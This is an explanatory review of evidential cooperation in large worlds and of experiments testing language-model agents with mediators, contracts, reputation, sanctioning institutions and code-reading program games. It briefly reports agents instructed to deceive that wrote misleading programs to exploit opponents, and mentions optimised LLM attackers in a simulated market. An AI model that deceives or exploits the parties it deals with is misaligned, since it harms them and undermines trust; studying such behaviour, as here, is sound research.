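Cooperation is harder to define when agents face different decisions. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* proposes that agents follow an abstract procedure in which they look for a joint policy covering everyone who is trying to decide what to do. Each participant should expect to do better under this policy than by simply pursuing its own values. The policy should also be fair, Pareto-optimal and easy for others to settle on. An agent's decision to follow this procedure could be evidence about a very different agent, even if their actions have nothing in common.

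Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If Bob transfers b dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5b − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − b. Any transfer between $2 and $2.50 benefits both. Finnveden considers equal expected gains the most natural choice, which gives a transfer of about $2.33 and a gain of about $0.17 each.

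More generally, let c be the probability that each agent's choice adds to the other's cooperation. An agent's leverage is how much it gives the other for each unit it gives up. If one of them can scale its contribution up or down, a deal that benefits both exists exactly when

c² × (Alice's leverage) × (Bob's leverage) > 1.

In the example, this is 0.25 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. If the two agents hold different beliefs about their influence, the product of the two beliefs replaces c².

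In a large universe, each agent's influence on those who share its values matters too. Finnveden imagines "clippers", who want paperclips, and "staplers", who want staples. A clipper can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, while a stapler can make one paperclip by giving up one staple. If each agent's influence on those with the other values is 0.1, a single clipper and a single stapler have no mutually beneficial deal, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 is 0.06, and it would have to exceed 1.

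Now suppose there are many of each, and every agent has an influence of 0.2 on others with its own values. The condition becomes

(0.1/0.2)² × 6 = 1.5 > 1,

so a deal is possible. With equal numbers on both sides, each stapler would have to make between two and three paperclips for every one that a clipper gives up. Below two, the clippers expect to lose more through each other's sacrifices than they gain from the staplers. Above three, the staplers do.

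The low absolute influence that prevented the deal between two agents is no longer an obstacle, because it now affects the costs as well as the benefits. But the sixfold advantage would not be enough if cross-value influence were less than about 41% of same-value influence. Finnveden expects cross-value influence to be weaker than same-value influence in most cases, since agents should usually have more influence on those who resemble them. The calculation also assumes that everyone knows how many agents are on each side and what they believe about one another. Agents who treat their own existence as evidence that their type is common could disagree about how many agents are on each side.

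### Can a subgroup do better by itself?

With more than two types, a compromise may fail because some agents would rather cooperate without the others. A compromise is coalitionally stable if no subgroup can make all its members better off by leaving and choosing its own actions. In Finnveden's three-agent example, agent 1 can press a button that takes $1 each from agents 1 and 3 and gives $3 to agent 2. Agent 2 has a button that takes $1 each from agents 2 and 3 and gives $3 to agent 1. Agent 3 can pay $1 to give the other two $1 each.

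| Who presses | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Everybody | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The agents can also transfer money to one another. If everyone presses, they have $3 to divide. Agents 1 and 2 can get $4 between them without agent 3, so they would reject anything less. Agent 3 would then lose at least $1, so it would prefer that nobody cooperated. Any three-way deal that leaves agent 3 at least as well off as if nobody cooperated is therefore unstable.

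Agent 3 might do better to accept that the others will cooperate anyway. Its alternative to a deal is then a loss of $2, and all three would gain from a deal in which agent 3 loses $1.50 and the others get $2.25 each. The example illustrates a result in Treutlein's report. With additive utilities, a stable compromise always exists if a subgroup that leaves must expect the worst that outsiders could do while pursuing an efficient plan of their own. If the subgroup can expect the outsiders to fall back to the Nash equilibrium, there may be no stable compromise. The Nash rule's agreement can also be unstable, even where stable ones exist. Treutlein counts this as a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, and suggests a different disagreement point that guarantees stability.

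Distant agents can't negotiate over who belongs to which group. Each has to guess which coalition the others have in mind, and this guess is one of the things that must correlate with the others' reasoning.

### What if agents can choose any procedure?

In most of these calculations, an agent either optimises for itself or follows a particular compromise. Finnveden acknowledges that people could also look for other cooperation protocols that would benefit them more, and says a better version of the procedure would have to consider these. But adding options can change what an agent's choice indicates about the other agents.

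Suppose half of all agents value one project, the other half value the other, and the compromise is an equal split. Suppose also that all the agents in each half make the same choice. The payoffs are then half those in the two-site example.

| | Group 2 splits | Group 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 splits** | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.35, 0.85 |
| **Group 1 keeps** | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Group 1 gains about 0.15 directly if it switches from splitting to keeping, but it loses about 0.35 if group 2 switches too. An agent in group 1 should therefore keep its resources if its influence on group 2 is less than about 41% of its influence on its own group.

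A high ratio is plausible when there are only two options. An agent that finds the case for compromise convincing has some reason to expect that agents with other values will too, because the case doesn't refer to anyone's values. But suppose the agent can choose any decision procedure. It could endorse the compromise but keep everything when the time comes to give it away, or it could pick from compromises that treat project 1 differently. If it searches for the procedure that best serves project 1, it will expect others who value project 1 to search in much the same way and reach much the same result. Agents who value project 2 would look for the procedure that best serves project 2, and may reach a different result. The agent's choice is then good evidence of what others who value project 1 will choose, but poor evidence of what those who value project 2 will choose.

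*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) presents a similar view of the correlations. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the decisions of humans or early AI systems, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. On the model of decision-making DiGiovanni sketches, agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If the ratio of the second correlation to the first dropped from 1 to 0.1, the possible gain in the example would fall from 41% to 0.5%, and an equal split would leave each group worse off than keeping everything.

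A wider search doesn't necessarily lower the ratio, however. If the two groups reason identically and face symmetric situations, every trick available to one has a counterpart for the other. An agent that decides to endorse the compromise and then keep its resources should expect the other group to do the same, so the trick gains it nothing. Differences in the agents' situations or reasoning weaken the correlation when they prevent the agents' searches from mirroring each other, and a longer list of procedures gives such differences more chances to do so.

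The agent must also decide which choice by the other agents corresponds to its own. For instance, if clippers demand 2.9 paperclips for every one they give up, which is close to the best deal they could get, the corresponding choice for staplers could be to demand the best terms for themselves or to accept the clippers' terms. An agent can't settle this before choosing, because the other agents are trying to work out what *its* choice implies about them. Treutlein argues that agents therefore have to make some choices while still forming their beliefs about one another. Commitments may influence those beliefs, so some of the problems of commitment races could return even without contact.

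Agents may also fail to follow through on their choices. Suppose someone decides today to promote a broad range of values, and next year gets a chance to do so that would badly set back their own. By then they already know what they decided today, so their new choice is evidence about agents who face a similar choice, but less clearly about agents deciding whether to adopt the general policy. If they can't bind themselves in advance, the evidence that made the policy attractive may no longer support the act. They could try to change their future motives, for example by spending time among people with other values. But this decision is much more specific than whether to cooperate, so it may be weaker evidence about distant agents.

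### How fragile are the correlations?

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, the forum author Jim accepts that people should engage in ECL in theory but argues, on more practical grounds, that this gives them no good reason to change what they do. To change their priorities, they would need counterparts with different values, and would have to know what those values are, how common they are, and how to help. Jim wrote the post in 2023 and later published it with a warning that it may no longer represent Jim's views.

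Jim argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information in sufficiently similar ways, and have received sufficiently compatible evidence. A person's conclusions can depend on their mood or on who presented an argument, so the decisions of even two slightly different versions of the same person may not be linked.

Fragility also breaks links with agents who share one's values, so it does not by itself favour keeping one's resources. As the example with a million agents showed, lowering both influences in proportion leaves the decision nearly unchanged. Jim's argument therefore also depends on the premise that whatever makes two agents decide alike tends to make them value the same things. Jim supports this premise with an analogy to evolution. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike probably share a recent ancestor,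 although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features. In the same way, most agents that decide exactly as Alice does probably resemble her in other respects, including their values. The rest will have unpredictable values, and trying to help them is more likely to waste Alice's resources than to bring her gains from trade.

The analogy suggests an effect but doesn't establish its size. People with the same upbringing and education often reason alike and still disagree about what matters. But they also disagree about decision theory, so a shared background guarantees neither similar reasoning nor similar values. Jim treats decisions as either linked or not, to keep the argument simple, whereas the models of Treutlein and Finnveden need only a difference in probabilities. The dispute is therefore about whether the ratio is closer to 1 or to 0, and neither side can measure it.

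### Are the correlations real?

A more basic objection is that there may be no fact about how strongly two distant decisions depend on each other. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) raises this objection to functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were selecting the output of a mathematical function that similar agents also compute. To apply the theory, the agent must know what else would be true if the function returned a different output.

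But a function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 2 and 3. Anything can be derived from a false mathematical statement, so logic doesn't determine which other facts would be different if 2 + 3 were 6. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that constructing the right account of these dependencies is an open problem. jessicata argues that the problem isn't well posed and that nobody can adequately formalise the theory.

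Evidential decision theory doesn't need an answer to that question. An agent that is still deliberating doesn't know what it will choose, so it can assign probabilities to others' choices conditional on each of its own. These probabilities describe the agent's beliefs, and reasonable agents could disagree about them. A clipper that thinks its ratio of influence is 0.3 and another that thinks it is 0.6 would disagree about whether to make staples. Since the agents never interact, they may never observe anything that would correct a mistaken estimate.

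Subjective probabilities needn't be arbitrary. For example, few people who accept evidential reasoning would doubt that an exact replica in the same situation will choose as they do. It is harder to judge how agents that are only partly similar will choose, and ECL relies on such agents. Jim assumes that links between decisions are objective facts, but notes that this is controversial and expects that the conclusion would hold without the assumption. Agents with no objective standard for these links could still cooperate if they happened to hold suitable beliefs, but they would have no guarantee that others held the same ones.

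### Heuristics instead of calculations

Some proponents reply that agents don't need to identify their counterparts or calculate an exact compromise. Lukas Gloor recommends broad cooperation heuristics, which Finnveden summarises as being more inclined to help other value systems and avoiding great harm to them. These rules are easier to apply across different situations than any detailed deal. A clipper can tell what it would mean for a stapler to avoid greatly harming others' values without knowing what a stapler's factory looks like.

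Suppose three agents can each spend $1 to give another $3, but agent 1 can help only agent 2, agent 2 only agent 3, and agent 3 only agent 1, so no two of them can trade. If they all think of the decision as "give or keep" and choose alike, each gains $2 by giving. An agent that follows a general rule therefore doesn't have to find the particular agents that can help it in return.

General rules also avoid some of the difficulties of calculating an exact compromise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which uses an older abbreviation for ECL, lists several ways in which participants may differ. Some values are easier to promote than others, some civilisations may be more likely to reason about ECL, and agents may know most about how to serve their own values. Agents that followed these rules could help others when they would give up little by doing so, without estimating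 all of these differences.

But it would still need to know how much to give. With square-root returns and q = 0.1, the best gift is 1.2% of an agent's resources. If everyone gives more than about 5%, both types end up worse off than if nobody gave, and at 10% they do about 1.6% worse. With the logarithmic returns used earlier, a gift of 10% would be close to the best one. The same rule can therefore help or harm depending on facts that agents may not know. A safer rule is to avoid doing great harm to others when that takes little sacrifice. Proponents also favour measures that many value systems might welcome, such as making future AI systems more cooperative towards agents with different values. Gloor himself questions whether humans can get enough of the details right to gain anything.

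### Choosing before one knows one's values

Another reply is that agents should choose a policy as if they had not yet learned certain facts about themselves, which decision theorists call an updateless choice. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a case where this changes what identical agents do. A thousand agents with the same decision procedure can each pay $1 to volunteer. If any do, the volunteers get nothing and everyone else gets $1 million.

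If the agents can't tell themselves apart or choose at random, they all do the same thing, so nobody should volunteer. If each agent has a number from 1 to 1,000, an agent that considers only what to do given its own number still won't volunteer. An agent that selects a policy before taking its number into account can choose "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", which is worth about $999,000 on average. Policies that name any of the other 999 agents as the volunteer are equally good, so the agents must also settle on the same one.

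An agent can also choose a policy based on values instead of numbers, which states what to do if it values project 1 and what to do if it values project 2. If it considers both equally likely and gives them equal weight, it will choose the compromise calculated earlier and give away 10% when q is 0.25. Agents with either set of values face the same choice of policy, so one agent's choice can be equally strong evidence about both groups. The ratio of influence is then 1, and agents don't start searching for procedures that favour their own project.

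Updateless choice may also solve a problem created by learning. Finnveden points out in *Implications of ECL* that agents who use evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned. An agent that found out what distant agents had chosen could no longer treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. Research into who those agents are could help it design a compromise, but might remove its reason for taking part. An updateless agent could learn such facts and still follow the policy it would have chosen without them.

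An agent that doesn't yet know which project it values has no single utility function for comparing policies, so it must weigh the two utility functions against each other. What counts as equal weight depends on the units used for each function, and the utilitarian rule has the same problem. Agents could use the Nash rule instead, but they would have to expect others to use it too. They also face this choice after they have learned their values. A clipper that already knows it wants paperclips has to be willing to follow a policy it would have chosen without knowing this, even when it now expects that policy to produce fewer paperclips.

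## What do AI agents do when given these protocols?

A theorem can show that agents could cooperate with the help of a mediator or a contract, but mutual defection is usually also an equilibrium, so researchers need experiments to find out which outcome real agents reach. Language models are convenient subjects because researchers can give them the rules of any game in plain text. Researchers had to build each earlier AI agent for one protocol, which made it hard to compare the same agent under several.

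Tewolde and colleagues made that comparison in their benchmark, CoopEval. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. They instructed each model to maximise its own points, didn't name the game, and gave the actions neutral labels such as "A0" and "A1".

### Four dilemmas and four kinds of protocol

One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. The others were:

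- **A public goods game.** Each of three agents can keep 1 or contribute it, and every contribution gives all three agents 0.5. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- **The traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets 2 more than its own price, and the other gets 2 less than the cheaper price. Both would like to charge 5, but each gains by undercutting the other until both charge 2.
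- **A trust game.** One agent decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. The second agent could keep everything and get 20, so a cautious first agent doesn't invest, and both end up with 4.

The models played each game once without a protocol, and then with each of the four families of protocols. Under repetition, they had an 80% chance of meeting the same partner again after each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, they met new partners each round and saw those partners' recent records. A second version also showed how the partners' earlier partners had behaved. Mediators and contracts worked much as in the theory, except that the agents had to design them.

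Every possible combination of models played every game under every protocol three times, except in the reputation games, where partners changed at random. This is cross-play, as in the 2021 experiments on agents with different bargaining norms. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, but three repetitions are too few to judge any single pairing, so the averages are more informative.

The table below shows the average payoffs as shares of the possible gain. A score of 0% means the agents did as well as if everyone had defected, and 100% means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

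| Protocol | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

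Without a protocol, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, but it kept its money in about 80% of its decisions in the public goods game.

Contracts and mediators did best overall. Repetition did better than either in the trust game, but the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma lowered its average. In those two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before their partners had done anything to provoke them.

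Cooperation dropped sharply when partners changed. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous round, so one defection could easily lead to others. They were also less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which is the opposite of what a reputation system should encourage.

The models cooperated less when they could also see how their partners' partners had behaved. In theory, this information should help agents do better, because an agent that defects to punish a defector looks like an ordinary defector if only its own actions are visible. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the longer record, or the way they worded it, does more harm than good.

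Equilibrium theory doesn't predict any of these differences. The study includes a proof that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation in these games if further rounds are likely enough. The proof uses simple strategies in which everyone cooperates until someone deviates. The ranking therefore reflects how well the models find and trust a cooperative equilibrium, so it could change as models change.

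### What happens when better-paid models spread?

Averaging over all pairings assumes that all six models are equally common. Users would presumably switch to the models that earn more, and Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology and game theory. Each model starts with an equal share of the population. At every step, the simulation calculates each model's average payoff against the current population, then increases the shares of models that earn more and reduces the shares of those that earn less.

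The study ran an exponential version of this rule for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. In its standard form, a model's share grows in proportion to e raised to the power of 0.1 times its payoff. A model that earns 1 point more than another therefore gains about 10% on it per step. If the two started with equal shares and their payoffs stayed the same, the first would be almost 150 times as common as the second after 50 steps.

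| Protocol | Gain with equal shares | Gain after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a protocol, selection removes the few cooperators because the others exploit them. With a protocol, selection tends to remove the models that use it badly. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator when they should have, so they earned less. Once these models become rare, the remaining ones cooperate almost perfectly.

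This also helps explain the low scores in the public goods game, which has three players. If two of the six models are unreliable, at least one of them appears in 56% of random pairs but 70% of random groups of three. Under repetition, the average payoff in this game rose from 1.17 to 1.50 after selection, the highest average the agents can achieve together.

Selection in this simulation can only choose among six existing models, but a developer with enough to gain might build a new one that exploits the survivors. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) studies this problem by optimising the prompts of language-model attackers in a simulated marketplace with several goods. It also extends the list of protocols to include governance, sanctions, courts and changes to who trades with whom.

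*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) compares commitment mechanisms in bank runs, debt rollover and crowdfunding, and examines why a mechanism that works in one setting may not work in another. Neither study reruns the original four games with newer models. All six models in CoopEval were available by the end of 2025, so its ranking of protocols may not hold for models released since mid-2026.

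### How well do the models write contracts?

In the mediation and contract games, every agent first proposed a mediator or contract. The agents then approved as many proposals as they liked, and the one with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Each agent decided for itself whether to delegate to the winning mediator. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it, unlike the one-sided promises of payment that can undermine cooperation.

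The designs had to follow a fixed format. A mediator's plan assigned one action to each possible number of delegating agents. A contract assigned a payment to each action, and the other agents shared its cost or its proceeds equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a contract could make each agent pay the other 2 points for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2 points. If only one cooperates, it gets 2 and the defector gets 1. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does.

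The models were fairly good at this task. Their proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two roles differ. Claude's contracts succeeded there 83% of the time, and the other models' between 50% and 67%. Mediators made cooperation an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and less often in the other two games.

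Voting made up for many bad proposals, since a group needs only one good design. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and agents signed the winning contracts at even higher rates.

Contracts benefited some models more than others. The version of Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude earned 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, and Qwen averaged 1.78. These two averages have large margins of error, so a few lopsided contracts may account for much of the difference. Still, a self-interested agent shouldn't sign a contract that leaves it worse off than refusing would. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

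In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) had already added formal contracts to games between simpler agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase its reward. They prove that if the agents can observe everything in the game and have a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' strategies are also in equilibrium from every later point in the game, which rules out empty threats.

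This result is stronger than a folk theorem because it excludes the wasteful equilibria instead of just adding good ones, but it doesn't make the outcome fair. If one agent can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer in the prisoner's dilemma, it does best to propose that both cooperate and that the other agent pay it almost 1. The other agent accepts because it still gets slightly more than the 1 it would have had without a contract.

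Christoffersen and colleagues also found that contracts raise practical problems for agents that learn by trial and error, and developed a training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, to reach outcomes with a high total reward. Language models can use a contract without this training because they can read its terms.

Agents can also write contracts in ordinary language. Wyse and colleagues, whose agents traded coloured chips and did badly when one side was stronger, tried several forms of contract, from formal ones to natural language. A written contract gives an outside authority the record it needs to enforce what the agents agreed. In CoopEval, a contract is a list of numbers that needs no interpretation, so it is easier to enforce than most real agreements would be.

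### Choosing between two institutions

The models in CoopEval could design a contract but couldn't choose to use a mediator instead. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose between an institution with sanctions and one without. They adapted a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people made the same choice. The human participants were reluctant to join the sanctioning institution at first, but over time they moved there and cooperated strongly, while the other institution emptied.

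In the version for language models, seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joins one of the institutions, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common project. The contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among that institution's members. If all seven agents join the same institution, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes.

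Members of the sanctioning institution can then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gives another member 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment takes 3 away. If all seven join, contribute everything and impose no sanctions, each finishes the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. Punishing is also a social dilemma, because only the punisher spends tokens on it, while every member benefits if the free rider starts contributing more.

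| | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
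| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than the four conventional models. Agents running on o1-mini gradually abandoned both the sanctioning institution and the project. One of them explained that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because nobody could enforce cooperation.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more cooperative and may make them less so. But in their results, o3-mini's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, although the last figure comes from a single run. Tewolde and colleagues later found that recent models defect in one-shot games whether or not they reason. They speculate that developers now train all models on text produced by reasoning models.

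The two studies also gave the models different instructions. CoopEval told them to maximise their own points, whereas the institution experiment gave them no goal. GPT-4o, which took part in both, usually kept its endowment in CoopEval's single-round game but contributed 69% of its tokens in the institution experiment, where it played repeatedly. A model's level of cooperation in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave under other instructions.

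To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, but every model, even the cooperative ones, did the reverse. A punishment destroys four of the group's tokens, while a reward only moves one token from one member to another. But a group that relies on rewards has to keep giving them, whereas a credible threat of punishment uses no tokens while everyone cooperates.

Punishment alone may not work for language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a public goods game in which the experimenters imposed a punishment stage and offered no alternative. Adding this stage raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Some models punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, before they had any history to respond to. The cooperative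 groups in the earlier experiment may have succeeded partly because they could use rewards.

In these experiments, all agents in an institution have equal powers. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) changes this by adding managers and elections to the public goods game, so that agents can compete for power. It also varies how much agents can see of one another's punishments.

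### Models that write programs

Agents that write programs can choose from many more options than agents that pick between two institutions. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether language models can understand programs written by others. The researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time.

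This ability is necessary but not sufficient for cooperation between programs. Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation both count as cooperative on this test, because both cooperate with a cooperator. To know whether it can safely exploit a partner, or whether the partner will exploit it, an agent must also predict how the partner's program responds to defection.

In the main experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each program received the other's code as input and played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one and see the results. Each match consisted of ten such cycles, and each pairing played ten matches. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game, the grid game in which players can take each other's coins.

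Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The second group, the cooperative agents, mostly wrote defensive programs and sometimes copied their opponents' ideas. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit others and were the only ones that often wrote misleading code. One deceptive agent wrote a program for Coin Game that simulated a greedy reply to each of its possible moves and picked the move with the best result.

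All three types generally earned the most against the cooperative type. The other two types exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also found that the programs' behaviour depended most on their opponent's code in the first cycle, and far less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became shorter and simpler, and ended up close to tit for tat. The agents still studied each other between games, since only about 10% of their later programs showed no link to the opponent's previous one. But the programs themselves mostly responded to past moves, as ordinary strategies for repeated games do. The experiment therefore shows less than its design would allow about program equilibrium, where cooperation depends on reading code.

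Under replicator dynamics, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting point in Coin Game, but in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, and the starting mix determined which emerged. According to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, reinforcement-learning agents that could see each other's policies did not converge to cooperation in an earlier study.

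*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes a closer approximation to program equilibrium. Its agents use a language model to interpret the opponent's code and base their own policies on that interpretation. They don't have to compare texts, which is fragile, or find proofs, which is difficult, but they are no longer guaranteed to read the code correctly.

### Did the agents choose, and did their values differ?

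The experimenters always settled part of the protocol in advance, and the agents' objectives were usually much alike.

| Study | What the agents chose | What the experimenters fixed | What each agent wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | The terms of a mediator or contract, and whether to use it | Which of four families applied | Its own points |
| Wyse and colleagues | The terms of a negotiated contract | The form of the contract | Its own score |
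| Christoffersen and colleagues | A contract from a given set | That contracts were available | Its own reward |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | One of two institutions, every round | The rules of both institutions | No stated goal |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Any program they could write | That programs could read each other | Its own payoff, with or without deception |

Most of these agents conflict only because the points go to different players. None of them differ the way a foundation that cares about malaria differs from one that cares about schools. The objectives in the program experiment come closest, but they differ in the methods an agent may use, and every agent still wants a high score for itself. The 2021 bargaining experiments gave agents different principles for judging outcomes but didn't let them choose a protocol.

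This matters most for contracts, which came first in CoopEval. Points in its games are worth the same to every player, so one agent can always compensate another. Tewolde and colleagues note that such compensation is often impossible in practice, for example when someone is attached to an item that would be worth less to anyone else. A foundation that cares only about malaria might accept money because it can spend it on fighting malaria, but an agent that wants to preserve a particular forest may accept no payment for letting it be destroyed.

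### Do the models reason or repeat familiar games?

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a language model could play it well by recalling what people have written about it, even if the game isn't named. CoopEval's instructions used only neutral labels, but Gemini 3 Flash still began one answer by identifying "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

It then worked out the answer anyway. If the model cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q + 1 − p. The model can't control q, and the payoff falls as p rises, so it set p to 0. The algebra is correct, but it also appears in textbooks.

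Models that always defected in the unmodified games wrote and signed contracts with payments that made cooperation the dominant strategy, and then cooperated. This is better evidence of reasoning than their choices in the unmodified games, because the standard textbook advice doesn't cover the changed incentives. The reasons they gave most often were their own payoff and the search for an equilibrium, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

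Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested for recall directly by replacing all the names in the programs with meaningless strings. o4-mini's accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 84.2%, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. Without step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, fell from 68.5% to 49.8%, so it seems to have relied heavily on names. But a model could still recognise tit for tat from the structure of the code, which renaming doesn't change. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also warn that discussions of these strategies in the training data may have influenced the programs the models produced.

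Other results look more like habit. The models in CoopEval did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest of the four games and probably the most common in their training data. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that an action was dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable", which makes sense in rock-paper-scissors but is a mistake when one action is dominant. The models that punished contributors before seeing any history weren't responding to incentives either.

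In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler version of reputation, the models' average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the probability of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. The higher probability should have made cooperation with changing partners easier to sustain, because a good reputation is worth more when further rounds are more likely.

With a fixed partner, the same changes made little difference, and the average payoff stayed between 1.77 and 1.86. This result is consistent both with a model that calculates its payoffs and with one that has merely learned that people cooperate in repeated games. Suppose that one defection ends cooperation for good, and let δ be the probability of another round. An agent that always cooperates expects 2/(1 − δ) in total, and one that defects expects 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more, so an agent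 that calculates correctly should cooperate at all three probabilities the study tried. At 40%, defecting would be worth 3.67 and cooperating 3.33, so a model that calculates should defect from the start, while one that has merely learned the pattern would still cooperate.
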